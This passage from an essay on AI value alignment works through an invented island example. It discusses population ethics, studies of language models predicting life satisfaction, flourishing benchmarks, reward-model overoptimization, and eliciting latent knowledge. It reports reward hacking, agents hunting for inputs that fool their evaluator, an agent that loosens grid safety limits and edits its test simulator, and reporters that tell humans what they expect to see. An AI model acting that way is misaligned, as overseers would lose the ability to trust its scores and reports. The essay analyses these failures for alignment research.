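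Winsberg's account suggests a way round the envelope. He thinks a person's values are components of their dispositions to choose, and that nobody needs to be able to list them. If a network learned how a person would choose between any two fully described futures, it could apply her values in situations no list had covered. It wouldn't be neutral, because it would apply her values and not her neighbour's. Nobody could read its billions of weights to see what those values were. Every application would still involve contested choices, but the network would make them.

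Winsberg would rather have people take part in the choices as they come up, an approach he has explored with Stephanie Harvard. He acknowledges serious difficulties. Only the modellers may be able to explain a model to a panel of citizens, and their explanation may reflect their own values. It is also unclear who should prevail if the modellers and the panel disagree. An agent that compares thousands of plans an hour adds another difficulty, because no panel could keep up.

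### Adding up lives

Even if everyone on the island agreed how well each person would live under every plan, they could still disagree about which plan is best. For example, life in three villages with equal populations might score 5 in each village under one plan, and 9, 7 and 2 under another. The government also has to choose between a future with 1,000 islanders who all score 8 and one with 2,000 who all score 5.

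| Outcome | Total | Average | Worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villages at 5, 5 and 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Villages at 9, 7 and 2 | 18 | 6 | 2 |
| 1,000 people at 8 | 8,000 | 8 | 8 |
| 2,000 people at 5 | 10,000 | 5 | 5 |

Someone who wants the highest total will choose the unequal villages, and someone who cares most about the worst-off will choose the equal ones. In the other comparison, the larger population has the higher total but the lower average. An evaluator with perfect knowledge of every life would still have to use one of these rules or some other rule.

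A compromise doesn't avoid the choice. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, penalises very low scores without ignoring the rest. It gives 5 for the equal villages and 5.01 for the unequal ones, but if the poorest village's score fell from 2 to 1.9, the equal villages would score higher. The facts about the villages don't show that the verdict should change at that point.

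### A circle of reasonable judgments

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Peter Eckersley uses theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius to explain why no formula will agree with everyone's firmest intuitions when populations differ in size.

Even simple formulas have disturbing results. Suppose a life scoring above 0 is worth living and one scoring below 0 is worse than no life at all. By total well-being, a million people at 0.01 are better than 1,000 at 8, because the totals are 10,000 and 8,000. Philosophers call this the Repugnant Conclusion. Maximising the average leads to what Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion. If 1,000 people live at 8, adding another 1,000 at 7 lowers the average to 7.5. Adding ten people in torment at −10 lowers it only to about 7.8, so by this rule it is better to add the people in torment.

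One of Arrhenius's simpler theorems uses four conditions that many people find plausible:

- **Quality:** There is some population of equally and very well-off people that is at least as good as any population, however large, with lives barely worth living.
- **Dominance addition:** Making everyone better off while adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.
- **Inequality aversion:** If some people are well off and enough others are badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to live equally at a level between the two, even one only slightly above the lower.
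- **Egalitarian dominance:** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one is equally well off and better off than anyone in the other, that population is better.

Suppose that lives scoring between 0 and 1 are barely worth living, and that 1,000 people at 8 are the population that the quality condition requires. The conditions then lead in a circle:

1. Start with the 1,000 people at 8.
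2. Raise them to 9 and add a million people at 0.2. By dominance addition, this is no worse.
3. Put all 1,001,000 people at 0.5. By inequality aversion, this is at least as good as the previous step. (If a million extra people aren't enough for that condition to apply, add more.)
4. Raise everyone to 1. By egalitarian dominance, this is better.

The fourth population is therefore better than the first, but the quality condition implies that the first is at least as good as the fourth. No formula that gives each population a single score can satisfy all four conditions, because the fourth's score would have to be both higher than the first's and no higher.

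A formula could still be right, because one of the theorem's conditions may be false. Some philosophers, for example, accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build a choice about which condition to reject into a powerful system while people disagree so much about it. The theorem matters less for choosing between a factory and a clinic than for deciding how many people will ever live, although Eckersley notes that even systems that allocate medical care affect how long people live and whether they have children.

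Training an evaluator on human judgments doesn't solve the problem. If the islanders agreed with every step, their comparisons would form a circle. A reward model gives each future one score, so it can't reproduce that circle and would have to contradict at least one of the islanders' judgments. Which one might depend on the comparisons its developers happened to include in the training data.

Eckersley suggests using an uncertain evaluator, which gives a probability that one future is better than another. Any complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each must add up to at least 100 per cent, and at least one of them must be 25 per cent or more. An agent could act only when one option was very likely to be better, and otherwise ask people to decide. Somebody would have to set the threshold for acting, but the agent would not treat a disputed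 judgment as certain.

### Guessing how satisfied people are

An evaluator can also be wrong about people. Researchers can test for this when people have already answered the same question about themselves. Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, used data on 1,000 World Values Survey respondents from each of 64 countries. They gave four language models each person's age, income, health, country and other details, and asked the models to rate that person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10.

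The models were off by an average of 1.57 to 1.80 points. A simple statistical formula was off by 1.37, but it had the advantage of being fitted to other people's answers in the same survey, while the models relied on their training. The difference is still not trivial, since the researchers note that 0.4 points is about the effect of losing a job or getting married.

The models underestimated how much satisfaction differs between countries. After adjustment for personal circumstances, national averages ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1 point above it. The models mostly kept countries within half a point of the United States, although their input included where each person lived. Their estimates were least accurate for very dissatisfied people. The models also gave too much weight to education and too little to how free people felt. An evaluator with the same weighting might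 overrate a well-run prison if its inmates were healthy and had degrees.

Giving a model a relevant fact can correct some of these errors. When the researchers told Claude 3.5 Haiku that average life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions, its predictions for four African countries improved. But a substantial gap remained, and its predictions for countries in other regions changed too. The published version of the study, *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), concludes that models should not replace people's own reports.

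*Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested six newer models on 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. All six correctly predicted that richer people are more satisfied on average, but their predictions for people with similar incomes varied too little. The standard deviation within income groups averaged 2.17 in the survey and between 0.86 and 1.64 in the predictions, which is 24 to 60 per cent too low.

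A good forecaster would do some of this too. If two people have the same profile but answer 3 and 9, the best single guess for both is 6. But anyone who treated those guesses as a description of the population would overlook the person at 3. The models were better at showing where satisfaction varies most. In their predictions, as in the survey, it varied more among poor people than among most richer people.

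Powdthavee also removed income from 2,000 profiles and gave them to Claude Sonnet 5. The pattern hardly changed, so the model must have been able to produce it from the other details. Designers may therefore not be able to stop an evaluator from taking account of wealth by deleting it from the description.

How much such errors matter depends on the standard. Suppose an evaluator sees the three unequal villages as half as far from their average as they really are, so that 9, 7 and 2 become 7.5, 6.5 and 4. The total is still 18, so the error doesn't affect someone who cares only about the total. The geometric mean rises from 5.01 to 5.8, so the unequal villages seem clearly better than the equal ones when the two are really almost tied. Someone who cares most about the worst-off will think the poorest village is twice as well off as it is.

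PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* describes a study with a similar design, in which researchers compared models' moral judgments with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries. The researchers suspected that models would overstate moral concern in Western societies and understate it elsewhere. Better surveys could help correct such a mistake, because it is about what people believe, but they could not show which society's moral beliefs an evaluator should use.

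### The same questions under two standards

Benchmarks of flourishing show more directly how the choice of standard affects a score. For *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) asked 28 language models 1,229 questions about matters such as health, money, relationships and character. Other language models, playing the role of experts, graded the open-ended answers. The best model scored 72 out of 100. These benchmarks grade advice and information rather than descriptions of whole lives, but their designers faced many of the choices that an evaluator's designer would.

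The benchmark builds on work by Tyler VanderWeele at Harvard, who treats religious community as a path to flourishing but not as one of its main components. Hilliard and colleagues chose to add faith and spirituality as a seventh dimension. They cite research that people with an active faith tend to do better in other parts of life, and they note that many believers regard communion with God as central to flourishing. The research would support calling faith a path to flourishing, but it can't show that faith is a component of it.

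They also chose to combine the dimensions with a geometric mean, so that a model's excellent scores on most dimensions can't make up for a very bad score on one. If an evaluator used this rule for lives, a contented atheist might score 90 on six dimensions and 10 on faith. Her overall score would be about 66. An ordinary average would give her 79, and leaving out faith would give her 90.

A follow-up, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing* (Skytland, Parsons and colleagues, 2026), graded 20 models by the general standard and by an explicitly Christian one. It kept the questions and scoring structure but changed the criteria and the roles assigned to the judges. The average score fell from 78 to 61 under the Christian standard. The drop was 31 points for faith but only 5 for health, where Christian and secular ideas overlap more.

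A typical answer to someone hurt by a friend recommended forgiving for the sake of healing, keeping a journal, and perhaps seeing a therapist. It did well under the general standard but badly under the Christian one, because it treated forgiveness as a way of coping rather than a moral duty. The models' ranking also changed. Grok 4 tied for first under the general standard, but seven models beat it under the Christian one.

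Skytland and colleagues conclude that the models tend towards a secular outlook that puts individual choice first. Their comparison shows that the same kind of evaluator can give very different scores when its designers change the standard. But the fall of 17 points doesn't measure how secular the models are, because the Christian criteria were also stricter. And because language models did the grading, the scores don't show how a group of Christians would have judged the answers.

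### When people disagree

Hilliard and colleagues defend the use of language models as judges partly by citing a 2023 study, which found that such a judge agreed with people more often than people agreed with one another. A model could get this result just by siding with the majority, even if it were no better a judge than a person. Suppose that on every question 70 per cent of people prefer one answer and 30 per cent prefer the other. Two people chosen at random will agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that always gives the majority's answer will agree with a random person 70 per cent of the time, but it will never give the answer that the other 30 per cent prefer.

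Whether this is a fault depends on why people disagree. If they disagree about how many islanders can read, the minority is probably mistaken, and siding with the majority is a sensible way to reduce error. But a minority that disagrees about whether the unequal villages are better than the equal ones may know all the same facts and care more about the poorest village.

More data reduces error, provided that it isn't biased in the same way as the old data, but it does much less to resolve disagreement. Suppose the government asks 100 randomly chosen islanders about the villages, and 60 choose the unequal plan. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points. With 10,000 answers from a larger island, it would be about 1 point. The government would then know almost exactly how people were divided, but not whether the larger group should get its way, whether to compromise between the plans,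 or whether the poorest village should have a veto.

In practice the two are hard to separate. Some of the 60 might change their minds after visiting a village at level 2, and Alexandrova's example of the orphans shows that people can learn what matters from seeing what happens. One test is to give both sides the same information and time to discuss it. If they then agree, the disagreement probably had a lot to do with facts. If they don't, the designer has to choose between their standards or find a fair way for them to choose.

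Many alignment researchers don't say which values they mean. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026), a review listed by Google Research, examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most of the papers did not define values and relied heavily on "preferences" as a stand-in, an example of what Alexandrova calls inattention.

Ahmed and colleagues also worry that developers who replace human annotators with synthetic data and model judges could leave people with fewer ways to contest a model's values. An islander who thinks the poorest village deserves more weight can argue with a panel of her neighbours, but if developers train one model on another's verdicts, she may never find out that anyone chose how much weight each village gets.

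## Whether learned judgment holds under search and in unfamiliar futures

Suppose the islanders settle on a standard and train an evaluator whose judgments they accept on every plan anyone has proposed. The search will consider thousands of plans that nobody would have proposed and pick the one with the highest score. A plan can score highest because it is very good or because the evaluator overrates it, and a more extensive search finds more plans of both kinds.

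### Gold and proxy scores

Measuring the damage directly would be expensive, because researchers would have to keep asking people to judge answers selected by more and more search. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a model in place of the people. They treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion weights, the "gold" model, as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers. Then they selected answers by proxy score and recorded the gold scores of those answers.

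They searched in two ways. In best-of-n, a language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself so that it writes answers with higher proxy scores. To put the amount of search on a scale, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's probabilities have moved from where they started. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which grows slowly: about 3.6 for 100 answers and 10 for 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the divergence, they found that these curves fitted the gold score:

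best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the improvement over the original model, α reflects how much the search helps, and β reflects how strongly further search pulls the gold score back down. Each method has its own values of α and β. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. If α is three times β, for example, the reinforcement learning peak is at about d = 7.4. The same d represents different amounts of search in the two methods, because reinforcement learning takes far more divergence to achieve a similar gain.

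The table shows the best-of-n curve for invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.0 | 0 |

True quality starts to fall after about 1,400 answers, while the proxy score rises throughout. If the formula holds that far, choosing from 200 billion answers is no better than picking one at random.

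Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could withstand more search. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues think the downturn happens mainly because the search moves outside the range of cases the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the point where length helps. Random error alone wouldn't produce the downturn, since the mediocre judge who chose among 100 plans made random errors and still gained from having more plans to choose from.

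They also warn that their experiment leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want. They could locate the peak only because they had the gold scores. Someone who trains an evaluator of flourishing has only the proxy score, which keeps rising even past the peak.

### What later work has found

The 2022 experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, which are now very old. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a gold model of 70 billion weights and asked how much search a given amount of training data can support. They proved a ceiling on the true gain:

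gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the divergence the designer allows, M is the number of comparisons, σ is how widely true quality varies, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further search can't raise the ceiling, and more data raises it very slowly. Even if every comparison were relevant to every question, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 37 per cent. In the experiments, the best true gain at each amount of data closely followed this square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern, even when a third of the labels differed from the gold model's preferences. The proof assumes that the answers vary in quality independently of one another, so a judge that can generalise might do better.

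Optimizing against an imperfect evaluator doesn't always make outcomes worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores everything too high by the same amount. It still ranks plans perfectly, so no amount of search can exploit the error. Errors do harm when they favour outcomes the search can produce. An evaluator of flourishing could be slightly wrong about every ordinary village without doing harm, but even one that was right about all of them could be ruinous if it misjudged a single kind of future nobody had thought of.

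Some of the mistakes that searches exploit are silly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), researchers trained a legal reasoning model against a proxy and tested it on 320 new examples. Its accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. Its answers also grew by an average of 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. The fixed rubric in the story-writing experiment by Motwani and colleagues did less harm, since the stories only stopped improving.

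It is unclear whether more capable models exploit a judge sooner. Gao and colleagues expected this, but found that a model with 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a different pattern with judges that reason before they score. The largest model, with 8 billion weights, reached the highest quality but began to decline after about 130 training steps, while a model half its size didn't decline until about step 320. Steps and divergence are different measures, and another model supplied the quality scores, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other.

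Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the most pessimistic argument. They consider an agent that knows exactly how its environment works and maximises a fixed score for outcomes. One of their examples is an agent that runs a power grid and has the goal of reducing outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, and then edits the simulator that was supposed to test its code. A designer can patch any particular failure like this one after noticing it. To be safe in general, Marklund and colleagues prove, the score must contain at least

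(1/p) × D

bits of information about what people really want. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about even the most attainable outcome, averaged over the environments it might face, and D grows as good outcomes become rarer. Nobody knows in advance which outcomes will turn out to be attainable, so the score has to be right about a great many of them.

How serious this is depends on D and p. If D is 4 bits and p is one in a million, the score needs half a megabyte of information. If p is one in a trillion, it needs 500 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the real requirement could be millions or billions of terabytes. They assume that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another or, in a second version, gives information only about outcomes in the same cluster.

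People do better than that. A child who learns that it is cruel to pull a cat's tail doesn't need a separate lesson about dogs. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx calls predicting the rest of our values from a limited sample the "value generalization problem". The theorem describes an evaluator that can't solve this problem, and we don't yet know how far a trained one can.

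Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, even a score containing very little information can lead to better results than acting without any, provided the agent doesn't optimise too hard. Designers can therefore get something useful from a flawed evaluator by limiting the search. But they would give up the brilliant plans that a powerful search was built to find, and without a gold score they would have to guess where to stop.

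### An agent that wants high scores

The alignment researcher Alex Turner thinks the design of such agents is at fault and that a better evaluator won't fix it. In two 2022 essays, the first written with Garrett Baker, he argued that if an agent's only aim is to find plans its evaluator rates highly, a plan that fools the evaluator into giving a high rating meets that aim.

Turner imagines a mother whose son has been misbehaving at school. She can make him care about working hard, or she can make him care about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first she would notice no difference. But suppose she has a crush on the gym teacher, so she slightly overrates plans that involve the teacher. The boy who cares about ratings starts hanging around the gym. As he grows cleverer, he finds larger errors in her ratings, until he discovers a meaningless set of scribbles and head movements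 that his model of his mother rates at ten million. The boy who cares about hard work has no reason to look for the scribbles and keeps doing his homework.

This can happen without tampering. Even if the evaluator were a mathematical function that nobody could alter, the agent would still look for inputs on which the function is wrong. Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that is secure against an agent of similar intelligence, and about 90 per cent confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter.

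He also thinks the problem is just as bad for simple goals, such as planting flowers or moving a strawberry, as long as the agent can search a large enough space of real-world plans. If so, the problem gives no special support to the claim that flourishing is too value-laden for the recipe. It doesn't refute the orthogonality thesis either, because an agent that exploits its evaluator is still a capable agent with a goal. Its goal is to reach futures with high scores, and the designer was wrong to describe that goal as flourishing or planting flowers.

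Turner's argument allows for good agents. For example, someone deciding how to spend an afternoon with his brother might think of five plans and pick the one that sounds most fun. He uses his own ratings, but he isn't searching all possible plans for the one he would rate highest. An agent could similarly care about people's lives, consider a moderate number of plans and avoid lines of thought it expected to mislead it.

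One reader answered with an agent that values diamonds and also "liemonds", which people don't want. Without trying to fool anybody, it fills the universe with liemonds because they satisfy its values as well as diamonds do. The boy who cares about hard work has a similar weakness if his idea of hard work includes copying out the textbook in beautiful handwriting. However an agent is motivated, some part of it has to recognise flourishing, and that part can be wrong.

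This reply is right that Turner's design doesn't remove the need for good judgment. Turner accepts that the second boy can be fooled, and claims only that the boy doesn't spend his life looking for ways to fool himself. The difference is one of degree, but it may be very large, because the harm in Gao's experiments depended on how strongly the search optimized. Another objection is that an agent considering every plan would beat one that held back. Turner answers that the first agent would waste much of its effort protecting its evaluator from its own ideas. Nobody has tested either claim on systems powerful enough to settle the matter.

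### What people care about and what the predictor describes

Mistakes can come from the predictor as well as the scoring, because the predictor's description of a future may leave out things people care about or have no words for them.

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI that learns his values by showing him pictures of possible worlds and asking him to rank them. In some of these worlds, a genocide is taking place in a distant country. A few of the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and he ranks those worlds low, but he doesn't notice the genocide in the others. The AI may conclude that he prefers genocides to go unreported.

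Better pictures would help with that example, but Wentworth thinks there is a deeper difficulty. He cares whether other people are happy, including people he will never meet, and not just whether they look happy to him. So his values depend on things he infers and can't observe. The evaluator's inputs would have to be those things, as they appear in his model of the world. The predictor has its own model, which may be far more accurate and divide the world up very differently. Wentworth uses the term "pointers problem" for the task of finding what in the world, or in the predictor's model, corresponds to the things in his own model.

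The things people care about probably often have a good match in an AI's learned model. Wentworth expects even an alien to notice trees, because looking at one tree tells you a lot about other trees. Hibbard's agent relied on such a match when it looked in its learned model for whatever its designer had specified. But some things people care about don't exist. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that uses this person's picture of the world will be wrong about the facts, and one that uses an accurate picture will find no ghosts to make happy.

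Suppose many of the islanders want their dead grandparents to approve of how they live, but the predictor's model contains no dead grandparents who could approve. The evaluator could ignore the wish, give a high score to any future in which the islanders believe their grandparents approve, or translate the wish into something that does exist, such as keeping up the graves and the old songs. Some islanders would accept this translation and others would find it insulting. No discovery about the afterlife or the songs would show which of them was right, so resolving the mismatch between the islanders' beliefs and the predictor's model requires choosing a standard.

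A follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* adds that even a perfect model of a human judge would not be enough, because a search that used one would favour "Siren Worlds", futures that look good to people but aren't.

### The diamond that only looks safe

The evaluator could try to protect itself by asking the predictor about anything suspicious in a forecast. This works only if the predictor's answers report what it has worked out.

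The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, calls the task of getting such answers "eliciting latent knowledge". Its usual example is a vault containing a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show, and a part called the reporter answers questions about the forecast. People have trained the reporter by grading its answers. In one forecast, the diamond stays on its pedestal. In another, a thief blocks the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place, then takes the diamond. The footage is the same in both, but the predictor's internal state is different.

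If the graders are right about every training case, two kinds of reporter would get perfect scores, and their training answers would be indistinguishable. A "direct translator" turns the predictor's internal state into an answer about the diamond. A "human simulator" outputs what a person watching the footage would believe. When the thief succeeds, the direct translator's answer is that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator's answer is that it is safe.

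In early 2022 the centre held a contest for solutions. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and gave prizes to 32, but the organisers could describe a case in which each main type of proposal would fail. Some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, because the human simulator gives the same answer whether or not the thief succeeds. The organisers replied that a bad reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers and invent any story that fitted the footage. These are worst cases, which the centre's *Prizes for ELK proposals* says may or may not come up in practice.

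*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the people or systems grading the answers make mistakes that a model can learn to predict, every "robustly capable" agent will reproduce the graders' verdicts, mistakes included. If the graders are perfect in training but would make mistakes elsewhere, training may still produce such an agent, though it doesn't have to. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), by contrast, proposes a way to make use of the graders' weaknesses. Developers would train a model under many levels of oversight, from poor to good, and tell it which level applied each time. When using the model, they would ask it to behave as if the oversight were ideal. The paper cites evidence that models often contain more knowledge than their answers reveal, including research that found signs in a model's internal activity of whether a statement was true.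 But training can't include ideal oversight, so the method depends on the model extending the pattern correctly.

If the island's predictor is a human simulator, asking it whether the islanders are free may reveal only whether a visitor would think so. An evaluator with excellent values could then approve of a police state. The same problem would arise if the goal were to make paperclips, since a camera can show paperclips that don't exist. The danger comes from how people train the system that supplies the facts. A goal of flourishing makes it worse only because so many of the relevant facts are easy to hide.

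### A contented island with different wants

Suppose that the predictor is honest, the description is complete and nobody is deceived. The search produces a plan to add a harmless drug to the island's water supply. Forty years later, the islanders have no ambition, no curiosity about the mainland and no interest in romantic love. They fish, cook and sing together, and they sincerely rate their lives at 9.6 out of 10. They have read their great-grandparents' diaries and feel sorry for the people who wrote them. They know about the drug and could take a free ferry to the mainland, but hardly anyone does.

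A search for high satisfaction could easily produce a plan like this, because it may be easier to change what people want than to give it to them. The evaluator has learned from ordinary lives, in which people who are content usually also get what they want, have chosen their way of life and have real opportunities. A rule based on any one of these features might fit the training examples well, but the different rules would lead to different assessments of the island.

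| Rule | Verdict on the island |
|---|---|
| People get what they want now | Excellent |
| People get what they would have wanted without the drug | Poor |
| People chose how their wants would change | Good for volunteers, poor for everyone else |
| People could live otherwise if they wished | Depends on whether a free ferry is enough |

The examples also include many changes in what people want, some welcome and some not. Most people are glad when an alcoholic stops wanting to drink, or when medication restores a depressed woman's interest in her friends, but sorry when a prisoner no longer wants to go outside.

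Philosophers and economists have long debated adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster starts from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He asks why a society should get credit for satisfying wants that its own limits shaped. He distinguishes the fox, whose change of mind happens without his noticing, from a Stoic who deliberately trains himself to want less. He also suggests a test, which is that if someone is free to do something and free not to do it, her wanting to do it can't be an adjustment to necessity.

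Amartya Sen uses the idea to argue against measuring well-being by how people feel about their lives. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), he discusses a health survey from 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent. Fewer than 3 per cent of the widows did, although they were an especially deprived group. Sen proposes looking instead at what people are able to do and be. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water and didn't think of their situation as wrong until they learned about alternatives from a government programme. She lists ten central capabilities that a society should make available whether or not people ask for them, including health, friendship and the ability to reflect critically on one's own life.

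These accounts explain why an evaluator shouldn't take the 9.6 at face value, but they don't settle what score it should give. By Elster's test, the islanders' wish to stay isn't an adjustment to necessity, because they are free to leave. But he designed the test for wants that shrink to fit people's options, and here somebody else has changed the wants while the options stayed the same. The islanders might do well on Sen's and Nussbaum's measures too, since they are healthy, literate and fond of one another. It is harder to say whether they can reflect critically on their lives, because they are intelligent enough to but the drug has removed any inclination. Nussbaum's list doesn't specify whether an ability still counts if nobody will ever want to use it.

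Discounting every preference that has adapted would also be a mistake. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has criticised the habit of dismissing disabled people's satisfaction with their lives as an adaptive preference. An evaluator that had learned to distrust contentment in unusual circumstances might make the same mistake.

A defender of learned evaluators could reply that the island case is less hard than it seems, because most people alive today would probably be horrified by the drug, and a model trained on their judgments would give it a low score. That may well be right for a plan this extreme, but relying on the score makes today's people the judges of how later people should live, and the drugged islanders would approve of the drug. The islanders of 1700 would probably have been horrified by divorce and by daughters who leave home to study. Milder plans would also divide people today.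 Half the adults might volunteer for a drug that removed only jealousy, and their children might then grow up with nobody able to explain the old love songs to them.

Somebody therefore has to extend the standard to cases it has never covered, for example by deciding that a change in people's wants is an improvement only if they agreed to it and can reverse it. Facts such as whether the drug's effects wear off are relevant to that decision. But past judgments are consistent with several extensions, and a human judge or a more intelligent evaluator would still need a reason to prefer one. The designer could tell the agent to avoid any plan whose score depends on which extension is right, much as Eckersley suggested for disputes about population. Choosing that rule is also a value judgment, because an agent that followed it a century ago might have refused to develop antidepressants.
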